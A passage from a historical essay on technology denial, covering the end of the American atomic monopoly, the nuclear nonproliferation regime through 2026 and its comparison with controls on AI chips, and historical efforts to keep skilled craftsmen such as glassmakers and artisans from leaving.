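Congress then chose much tighter control. An early bill had called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", but a section on "Control of Information" replaced that passage, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The final *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on making plutonium or enriched uranium and on using them for power. It exempted only data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish.

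Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the 1946 definition required no official action. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that the law could be read as making nuclear weapons information "born secret", whoever produced it. On that reading, a university physicist who worked out part of a bomb design from published papers would immediately hold secret data. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

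The Act also made it illegal for private American companies to build a rival programme, though they could work for the government's. The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could transfer more than trivial amounts of mined uranium without a licence, and inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for atomic weapons.

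*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists prepared a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 came too late to stop the most serious leak. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.

British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos under a wartime agreement, and their government expected the partnership to continue. But Truman refused in April 1946 to help Britain build a plant, and the new Act then barred the exchange of information with any foreign country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. In January 1947, British ministers decided to build their own bomb. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) traces the attempts to repair the relationship, from a limited exchange of information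 in 1948 to the failure of further talks when Fuchs's spying came to light in 1950.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. William Penney led the design, drawing on knowledge he had gained at Los Alamos before Congress cut off nuclear cooperation. The cut-off probably slowed Britain and strengthened its determination to have its own bomb, although ministers also wanted one for the country's standing in the world.

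### The Baruch Plan

Other officials thought that the monopoly would end whatever the United States did. Stimson (1945), the Secretary of War, warned Truman in April that controlling the weapon would require "thorough-going rights of inspection" beyond anything the government had considered. He urged a direct approach to the Soviet Union that September in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. A committee under Dean Acheson and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal then drew up a plan for international control. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (March 1946), they wrote that such control meant accepting from the outset that the monopoly could not last, and that adopting it would probably end the monopoly sooner.

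The advisers did not believe that inspectors could prevent cheating as long as countries ran their own uranium mines and plants, because much of the work is the same for power stations and bombs. They wanted an international body to own and run the dangerous activities and leave the safe ones to individual countries. If a government then seized a mine or a plant, other countries would know at once that it was trying to build bombs.

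The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once a system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before setting up controls, and it insisted on keeping the veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, records that the negotiators admitted in May 1948 that they had reached a stalemate. They suspended the talks in November 1949.

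Historians still disagree about whether the offer was sincere. The order of the stages is the best evidence that it was a way to prolong the monopoly. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned about the Soviet programme, while Soviet scientists would have lost time and secrecy. The punishments would also have depended on votes in a body where the United States had far more friends. Meanwhile the American programme carried on. In November 1945, Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, assumed that the country would keep making at least the explosive material for bombs while it negotiated. The navy tested two bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech.

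On the other side, Acheson and Lilienthal's groups had openly planned for the end of the monopoly, which suggests that keeping it was not their only aim. If the United States had disarmed first, it would also have had no protection against a hidden Soviet bomb. Wu criticizes American policymakers for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed, which is a charge of poor diplomacy more than of bad faith.

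Probably some of the Americans wanted an agreement and others were content to see the talks fail. Their motives may not have affected the outcome much. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and it is hard to imagine him letting foreigners run Soviet mines under any timetable.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told Stimson in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Most later forecasts were less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) collects several and credits the Air Force with coming closest. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) gives the intelligence estimates.

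| Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Groves, to Congress | In twenty years |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid to late 1950s |
| Many scientists | 1952 |
| American intelligence, October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| American intelligence, December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| American intelligence, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| British intelligence, July 1948 | By January 1951 |
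| Actual test | August 1949 |

American estimates of the Soviet atomic program got worse as analysts did more work. Steury, a CIA historian, blames this largely on their faith in the ore monopoly. They relied on prewar geological surveys, concluded that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, and played down evidence that didn't fit.

The most striking evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany. In January 1947 an informant there reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium is used to extract uranium metal, and that quantity had no other plausible use. Analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they rejected the idea that it was doing so because they believed Soviet ore reserves could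 not support a programme of that size.

Analysts also assumed that Western restrictions on equipment were holding up Soviet laboratories. (Steury attributes these restrictions, from 1946, to the export-control committee CoCom, which did not exist until 1949.) In July 1948 the analysts raised their figure for Soviet uranium. According to the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, this increased the number of bombs they expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but they still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first one.

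Better intelligence could also mislead analysts. A July 1949 document in the National Security Archive reports definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. Analysts reasoned that if the Soviet Union used only heavy-water reactors, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951, but its first plutonium reactor used graphite.

According to Burr, the head of the CIA told Truman on 9 September 1949 about unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific, possibly from an atomic explosion in Asia. Eleven days later, three weeks after the Soviet test, the agency's analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb.

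### How much time the spies saved

Oleynikov says Kurchatov had studied more than 200 intelligence reports on the American project by the time he set up his laboratory in 1943. Fuchs's information later gave him a working bomb design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, which means espionage saved two or three years at most. Soviet designers were clearly able to do the work, since they had a better bomb of their own by 1951.

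We can't simply add these years to the one that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved, because plutonium was the slowest part of the bomb to produce. The first production reactor started only in June 1948, and the designers could not test a bomb until it had made enough plutonium. Having a stolen design earlier saved no time if the plutonium wasn't ready. The spies' reports on reactors and plutonium probably saved more time, because they helped Kurchatov decide early what to build.

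Britain is a rough comparison. Some of its scientists had helped design the American bomb, yet it tested its own three years after the Soviet Union did. The Soviet government started its full-scale effort earlier and devoted far more resources to it, including prison labour and entire closed cities. The Nuclear Museum quotes Groves as writing in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. He underestimated both what a dictatorship could achieve by concentrating on a single project and Soviet physics, which was already strong before the war, as *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) points out.

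German scientists also helped, but less than Americans in the 1950s liked to think. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without them, but that they sped up the work. Nikolaus Riehl, for example, set up the production of uranium metal. Many of the others worked on enriching uranium, but the 1949 bomb used plutonium.

The United States had also revealed the most basic fact about the bomb, that it worked, by using it. Until July 1945 nobody could be certain of this, and a cautious government might have hesitated to spend a fortune on building one. Hiroshima removed that doubt. Steury calls this an "incalculable" advantage, and secrecy could not have undone it.

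### Why the United States did not attack

The surest way to keep the monopoly was to destroy the Soviet programme. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country without a firm alliance with it have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them. Some air force officers and politicians argued for preventive war in the following years.

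At first the United States lacked the means to preserve its monopoly by force. It had about thirteen bombs in mid-1947, and it had cut its armed forces from twelve million people to about one and a half million. A Soviet army in the middle of Europe could have answered an atomic attack by marching west. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs received a study of the planned air offensive, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). It concluded that bombing seventy cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself bring surrender. American intelligence did not know the locations of all the Soviet atomic plants, which a smaller strike on those plants alone would have required.

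Preventive war also raised political and moral objections. An unprovoked attack would have killed huge numbers of civilians, and the United States would probably have lost its allies. NSC 68, the policy review that followed the Soviet test, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The mistaken forecasts may also have discouraged an attack, since officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had little reason to start a war in 1948.

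### What one case can show

The American experience shows that controlling nearly all the known supply of a vital material does not guarantee that a monopoly will last. It is a poor guide to how long such monopolies usually last, because the Soviet Union was an unusually dangerous rival. It had a huge industrial base, spies already inside the project and an army occupying territory that contained uranium. A poorer country might have needed decades or given up, and the later nuclear export rules apply mostly to such countries.

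The United States also held back. It published the Smyth report, kept its army small and would not go to war, so we can't infer from this case what a more ruthless country might achieve with such a monopoly. We also can't know whether Stalin would have had his bomb in 1948 if the Combined Development Trust had not existed.

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but the United States kept its lead long afterward. In 1949 it had more than a hundred bombs, while the Soviet Union had only just built its first. Even so far behind, the Soviet Union gained a great deal, because a few atomic bombs are enough to make an enemy hesitate.

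## The nuclear nonproliferation regime as long-lasting technology denial

The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, but for more than half a century a few states have kept most others from getting nuclear weapons. They have used treaties, inspections, export rules, bargains and threats, which together make up the nuclear nonproliferation regime. These states include bitter rivals, so they resemble a closed club more than a monopolist. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although the technology dates from the 1940s and far more countries have the industry to copy it.

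### The treaty and its two classes of member

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since then.

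The non-nuclear members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the five nuclear members promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, for which the treaty sets no deadline. Many governments thought this unfair from the start. Argentina's diplomats called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Members can leave on three months' notice.

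Most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. A state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours also lack them, and membership made it easier to buy reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union also bribed and threatened some of their client states into signing.

### Inspections and export rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system known as safeguards to check that members keep nuclear material out of weapons. Each country declares its material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to collect stray uranium particles. They aim to notice in time if a country diverts enough for one bomb, which the agency estimates at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more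 than 14,000 days in the field in one year, visited over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions about 179 states.

Inspectors can easily miss a plant that nobody has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The IAEA then wrote an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in member states that sign it.

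Supplier countries created the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They published their rules in 1978, and in 1992 the group added ordinary industrial goods that are also useful for making bombs. The rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 the members granted India an exemption.

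Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear power is less of a proliferation danger than it looks. Reactors give a country more of the technical skills it needs for a bomb, but other governments are also more likely to detect a secret weapons programme there, and sanctions would do more damage because the country depends on foreign fuel and parts.

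### Sanctions, guarantees and force

The United States has done more than anyone else to enforce these rules. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, to friends as well as enemies, was a third aim of American grand strategy, alongside containing communism and opening up the world economy. He sorts the methods the United States used into legal agreements, coercion and assurance.

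Assurance comes mostly from alliances. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb, and it could lose that protection by building one. In the mid-1970s, American officials warned South Korea that its nuclear plans endangered the alliance, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), also by Miller, argues that the threat of sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Congress made that threat credible with laws passed in the late 1970s. Miller finds that sanctions since then have deterred new programmes but failed to stop those already under way. Governments that would suffer badly from sanctions had good reason never to start a programme, so nobody had to punish them. The governments that started one anyway were those that cared least about sanctions.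 Miller argues that sanctions have a poor reputation because people remember these cases, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs in spite of them. The timing of the decline in new programmes fits his argument, but the Suppliers Group published its rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to sanctions.

States have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger and better hidden programme. In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants but decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

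Gavin's critics think he makes American policy sound too consistent. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017) collects several of their reviews. Leopoldo Nuti points out that in the 1950s the United States shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, sometimes with dangerously little control over them. Hal Brands cites Pakistan, whose help Washington wanted against the Soviet Union. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of the objections to Pakistan's bomb programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Julia Macdonald wonders what would not count as nonproliferation policy if even stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries does.

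When the United States failed to stop a country from developing nuclear weapons, it often tried to limit the damage. Rabinowitz and Miller found that American officials pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to hide their weapons and not to test them. Israel has never openly tested a bomb, which has given its neighbours less reason to build their own. A state that holds a technology can therefore still gain something by putting pressure on another state that has acquired it.

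### The record since 1963

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy argued for a ban on nuclear tests. He warned that unless such efforts succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Only six more countries have built nuclear weapons since then, and one of the six later gave them up.

| What happened | Countries |
|---|---|
| Tested before the treaty's cut-off date | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China |
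| Built bombs outside the treaty and kept them | Israel, India, Pakistan |
| Built bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined | South Africa |
| Joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested in 2006 | North Korea |
| Gave up Soviet warheads left on their territory | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Explored or pursued a bomb and stopped short | Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Argentina, Libya and others |

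More than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* notes that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The latter claim makes the inspections sound more effective than they were, because North Korea was still a member when it started up the reactor that later supplied its plutonium.

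The regime has been much less successful against major powers. The Soviet Union, China and India all got the bomb despite efforts to deny it to them or slow them down. Most of the countries that stopped short of building one were smaller, depended on an ally or had no pressing enemy.

### Measuring the treaty's effect

It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the treaty. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among its members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are poor because governments hide their weapons programmes. Very few countries have built a bomb, so reclassifying one or two cases can change a study's result.

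The bigger problem is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose ten of 100 countries want a bomb, and a treaty changes nobody's mind. Eight of the ten stay out, along with 12 countries that have other reasons. Then 40% of the outsiders pursue a bomb, compared with 2.5% of the members, so the treaty looks very effective even though it has done nothing.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this. The two political scientists estimated how likely each country was in each year to have ratified the treaty, based on its circumstances. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated the yearly chance of pursuit at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.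 If those rates held for twenty years, about three quarters of non-members would pursue a bomb at some point, compared with about a fifth of members.

The matching works only if the data capture how much each government wanted a bomb, and governments have good reason to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question, because countries didn't join the treaty at random. The estimate also can't separate the effect of the treaty's promises from that of the inspections and penalties that come with membership. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, but the sixfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much.

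### Collusion between rivals

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model to argue that the regime has to be both a grand bargain that most countries accept willingly and a cartel through which the nuclear powers force everyone else to go without nuclear weapons. These two common views are usually presented as alternatives.

Most countries would rather live in a world where few have nuclear weapons, so they will go without them if they expect others to do the same. But some want the bomb whatever the others do, and if they get it, their neighbours will reconsider. Somebody therefore has to coerce the holdouts. This takes so many resources that the superpowers can do it only if most countries comply voluntarily. The superpowers also have to work together, since each would otherwise be tempted to leave the coercion to the other or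 to go easy on its own allies.

In this account, the superpowers began to cooperate after seeing how their nuclear-armed allies behaved. France became more independent of NATO and China broke with Moscow, so both superpowers concluded that even an ally's bomb was bad for them. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its rules, and report that the results support it. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

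Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach it. Macdonald asks what will happen if one superpower has to bear the burden alone, or if China does not want to cooperate as the Soviet Union did.

According to Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland in *A subtle call to greatness*, the United States could push harder for nonproliferation after the Cold War because countries under pressure could no longer turn to a rival superpower. In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. This suggests that a single dominant power can enforce denial without a partner, at least while no other country is strong enough to protect those that resist. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that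 American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective.

### Unable or unwilling

The physicist Scott Kemp doubts that keeping technology from countries explains much of the recent record on nonproliferation. He studied the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 in the middle. Engineers can enrich the gas to bomb grade by passing it through many centrifuges in turn. A small centrifuge plant is easy to hide because it needs far less space and power than the Manhattan Project's enrichment plants.

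Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled imports. He drew on the histories of about twenty national programmes and on formerly secret British and American studies. He found that small teams with modest resources had succeeded in fourteen countries, according to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). The technology had not changed while industry in ordinary countries improved, and by the 1980s the barrier to building it had gone.

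Most of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. In *3 Questions*, an interview with MIT News, Kemp says they held back because they faced no serious threat and valued their ties with countries such as the United States, and because many thought that responsible states should do without nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

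Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, accepts that many states had no motive to build a bomb but thinks building one is still hard. Owning a design isn't enough, because engineers also need tacit knowledge, reliable factories and competent managers. His main example is the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan needed six years to get its centrifuge working, whereas countries that developed their own simpler machines took about two on average. Libya never got far. Western intelligence agencies infiltrated Khan's network, and because its customers all used the same parts, what the agencies learned about one programme helped them trace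 and sabotage others.

Comparing six years with two is not quite fair, since countries that buy stolen plans often start with weaker industry. North Korea also did better than the other customers by choosing a superior design and quickly learning to make the parts itself.

Kemp is probably right that export controls no longer stop a competent industrial country from enriching uranium. He still sees a use for them in blocking access to better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and in hindering badly run programmes such as Libya's. But restraint and denial are hard to separate. A government that gives up the bomb to keep its trade and alliance with the United States is restraining itself partly because the United States has threatened to end them. This is still denial, but the country that holds the technology achieves it by changing what other governments want, and only rarely by withholding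 parts.

### The regime in 2026

The treaty's 191 parties hold a conference every few years to review it. The latest, from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after those of 2015 and 2022. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran had clashed from the first day. The chair did not say who had blocked agreement.

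Negotiators had already weakened the text a great deal. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that by the last day, the draft no longer accused Iran of breaking its obligations or mentioned North Korea's programme. It had also lost a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, which limited their arsenals until it expired in February.

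The review conference's failure does not change any member's legal duties, and no country has followed North Korea out of the treaty. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three failed conferences got stuck on a single regional issue. Any member can block a final document, so a failed conference is weak evidence of how the other members see the treaty.

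Iran is a more serious test. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the deal in November, according to Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

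Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further to the usual bomb grade of about 90%. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the uranium was. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors had recently visited only the power station at Bushehr. Iran says inspections can't resume while the American military threat continues, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

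The bombing set back Iran's known plants. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he had seen no sign of attempts to repair them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's programme is peaceful without inspectors* (2026). But the attacks also deprived outsiders of their best source of information about the uranium, which matters more if Kemp is right about how easily a country can hide centrifuges. Other governments may also conclude that only a finished bomb would have protected Iran, since nobody has bombed nuclear-armed North Korea.

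The great powers no longer cooperate on Iran as they once did. In the autumn, Russia and China voted against even discussing Iran's nuclear programme in the Security Council. They lost by eleven votes to two, but their opposition matters because, in Coe and Vaynman's theory, enforcement depends on the strongest states working together.

### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Several writers have proposed a similar regime for AI, with advanced chips in place of uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Countries would gain access to chips in return for accepting inspections, as they gained access to reactors under the NPT. Members could still develop frontier AI, so the agreement alone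 would not create two permanent classes of countries. However, he also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, which could create such a division.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also compare chips with uranium, but they want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They do not expect to deny AI to great powers, which they think would sabotage any rival that tried to gain a monopoly. Their aim fits the nuclear record better than a plan to stop China would, because strong states have mostly succeeded in denying the bomb to weaker ones.

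| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use good on the Suppliers Group's list | 1 to 3 companies at many steps, by Belfield's count |
| Detection | Radioactive, and leaves particles that inspectors can find | No such trace, though very large data centres are conspicuous |
| Civilian use | Most power stations need uranium enriched to 5% or less, far below bomb grade | The same chips serve businesses, scientists and armies |
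| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | No fixed amount; less each year for a given capability |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a trained model |

Chips have the advantage in the first row, because their supply chain has more chokepoints. Belfield also points out that the largest training runs need huge and expensive sites. He expects that one could use five gigawatts by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could hardly miss a data centre of that size. Finding smaller clusters, or people who merely run a stolen model, would be much harder.

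AI's lack of a separate civilian product is a bigger obstacle. The NPT could offer countries nuclear power without the bomb because reactor fuel and bomb material differ, even if the same centrifuges can make both. A country that gave up the most capable AI systems would also give up much of their commercial and scientific value. In Coe and Vaynman's model, most countries must comply willingly, which is far more likely for a weapon few of them need than for a technology nearly all of them want to use. Enforcement for AI would therefore have to cover many more countries, including rich ones with their own engineers.

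Slow technical change has both helped and hurt efforts to deny others nuclear technology. Officials could use much the same list of controlled goods for decades, but ordinary industry eventually became capable of building a 1960s centrifuge. AI changes much faster, so a list of banned chips soon goes out of date. Fast change can also help the holder of the technology, but only against a rival who needs the newest systems. A few bombs of 1945 design can still deter an invader, and older AI systems might also be good enough for defence.

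Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. The nuclear regime has never faced a change like that. The centrifuge made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, but no centrifuge can reduce the amount of uranium-235 that a bomb of a given design requires.

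## Confining scientists: closed cities, prison laboratories and emigration bans

Libya's centrifuge programme never got far, partly because it had few engineers with the tacit knowledge to use the plans it had bought. Such knowledge spreads mostly when the people who have it move. Companies try to keep these people with non-compete agreements, but a state can also close its borders or imprison them.

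Early industrialists learned how much they depended on skilled workers. In 1783 someone sent a spinning mule, then one of the newest cotton machines, from England to Philadelphia. Joseph Hague had built an older type of spinning machine there but could not assemble the mule, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). French ironmasters had similar trouble with puddling, a way of purifying iron by stirring it in a furnace. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023) describes how Georges Dufaud brought in Welsh puddlers from 1820 and resented their high pay. The Frenchmen he had trained, who started at 22 to 25, wasted more fuel and iron, and he expected only their children to match the British.

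### Can a weapon be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if it stopped practising. They note that the first bomb's designers badly underestimated the engineering. In a summary for *The Independent*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand people. Most later nuclear programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though their engineers knew that a bomb was possible, which suggests that designing one takes more than following a recipe.

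Modern bomb designers told the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needs years of work alongside experienced colleagues to develop good judgement. If design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, anyone who wanted to build the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention only in a "qualified" sense, since the books and the knowledge that the bomb works would remain.

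One objection is that the simplest bomb, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, needs so little judgement that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without first testing the design. A country with enough enriched uranium could probably also build one without a test. Another objection is that inexperienced people have designed a more complex bomb. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory hired young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible plutonium design in under three years. They did not have to build it, which would have taken many other skills. A future team would also have far better computers and machine tools than the people it was trying to imitate.

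The United States has lost one such skill by accident. When it began refurbishing an old warhead in the 2000s, it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Engineers restarted production, but the problem delayed the work by about a year and added $69 million to its cost. Tacit knowledge can thus disappear within a generation, but a rich country with samples and records can recover it fairly quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats lost skill as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling the institutions and materials. A monopolist may therefore gain years by keeping experts from a rival, but the rival can still learn by practising.

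### Glass and porcelain

Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291, mainly because of the risk of fire. The move also made the glassmakers easier to watch. The city forbade them to work abroad and sometimes threatened the relatives of those who did. It also gave them high status, and a glassmaker's daughter could marry a nobleman without the couple's children losing noble rank. Murano's clear crystal glass dates from about 1450. By the mid-1500s, emigrants were making Venetian-style glass in Antwerp, and one of them, Jacopo Verzelini, later did so in London. In the 1660s the French government lured Venetian mirror makers to Paris, and by the end of the century French workshops could cast larger mirrors than Murano could blow. Venice kept its lead in fine glass for a long time, but demand for its glassmakers' skills gave them a good reason to leave.

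Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young alchemist who claimed he could make gold, fled in 1701 from Prussia to Saxony, where the ruler, Augustus the Strong, locked him up. Böttger made no gold, but in 1708, working with the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus and others, he made the first European hard porcelain of the Chinese kind. Augustus opened a factory in a castle at Meissen in 1710 and gave the recipes for the clay and the glaze to different men.

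Once the factory was running, Augustus had many workers to watch as well as Böttger. One of them, Samuel Stölzel, went to Vienna in 1719 and helped a new factory there make porcelain. The secret had lasted about nine years after Augustus's factory opened. Böttger had regained his freedom in 1714, in poor health, and died at 37.

### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

In 1719 Britain made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. The financier John Law had just taken 200 to 300 people to France, including wives and apprentices. Later laws covered more trades and banned the export of many machines. An artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property, and a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers still moved to France between 1710 and 1800, according to a count by the historian J. R. Harris that Bensimon cites.

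The laws worried French agents, and the authorities arrested some of the workers these agents recruited. But port officials could not easily tell a skilled artisan from a labourer, and about 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' ingenuity. He also quotes Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who escaped to Boston with his tools. When customs officers there asked how he had left without swearing a false oath, he replied with a line of poetry blaming whoever imposes the oath.

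Foreign rewards worked against the ban too. Jeremy notes that the cotton spinner Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder. The law also discouraged emigrants from coming home. William Huskisson, president of the Board of Trade, argued in 1824 that many would have returned when business abroad was bad if they had not feared the law.

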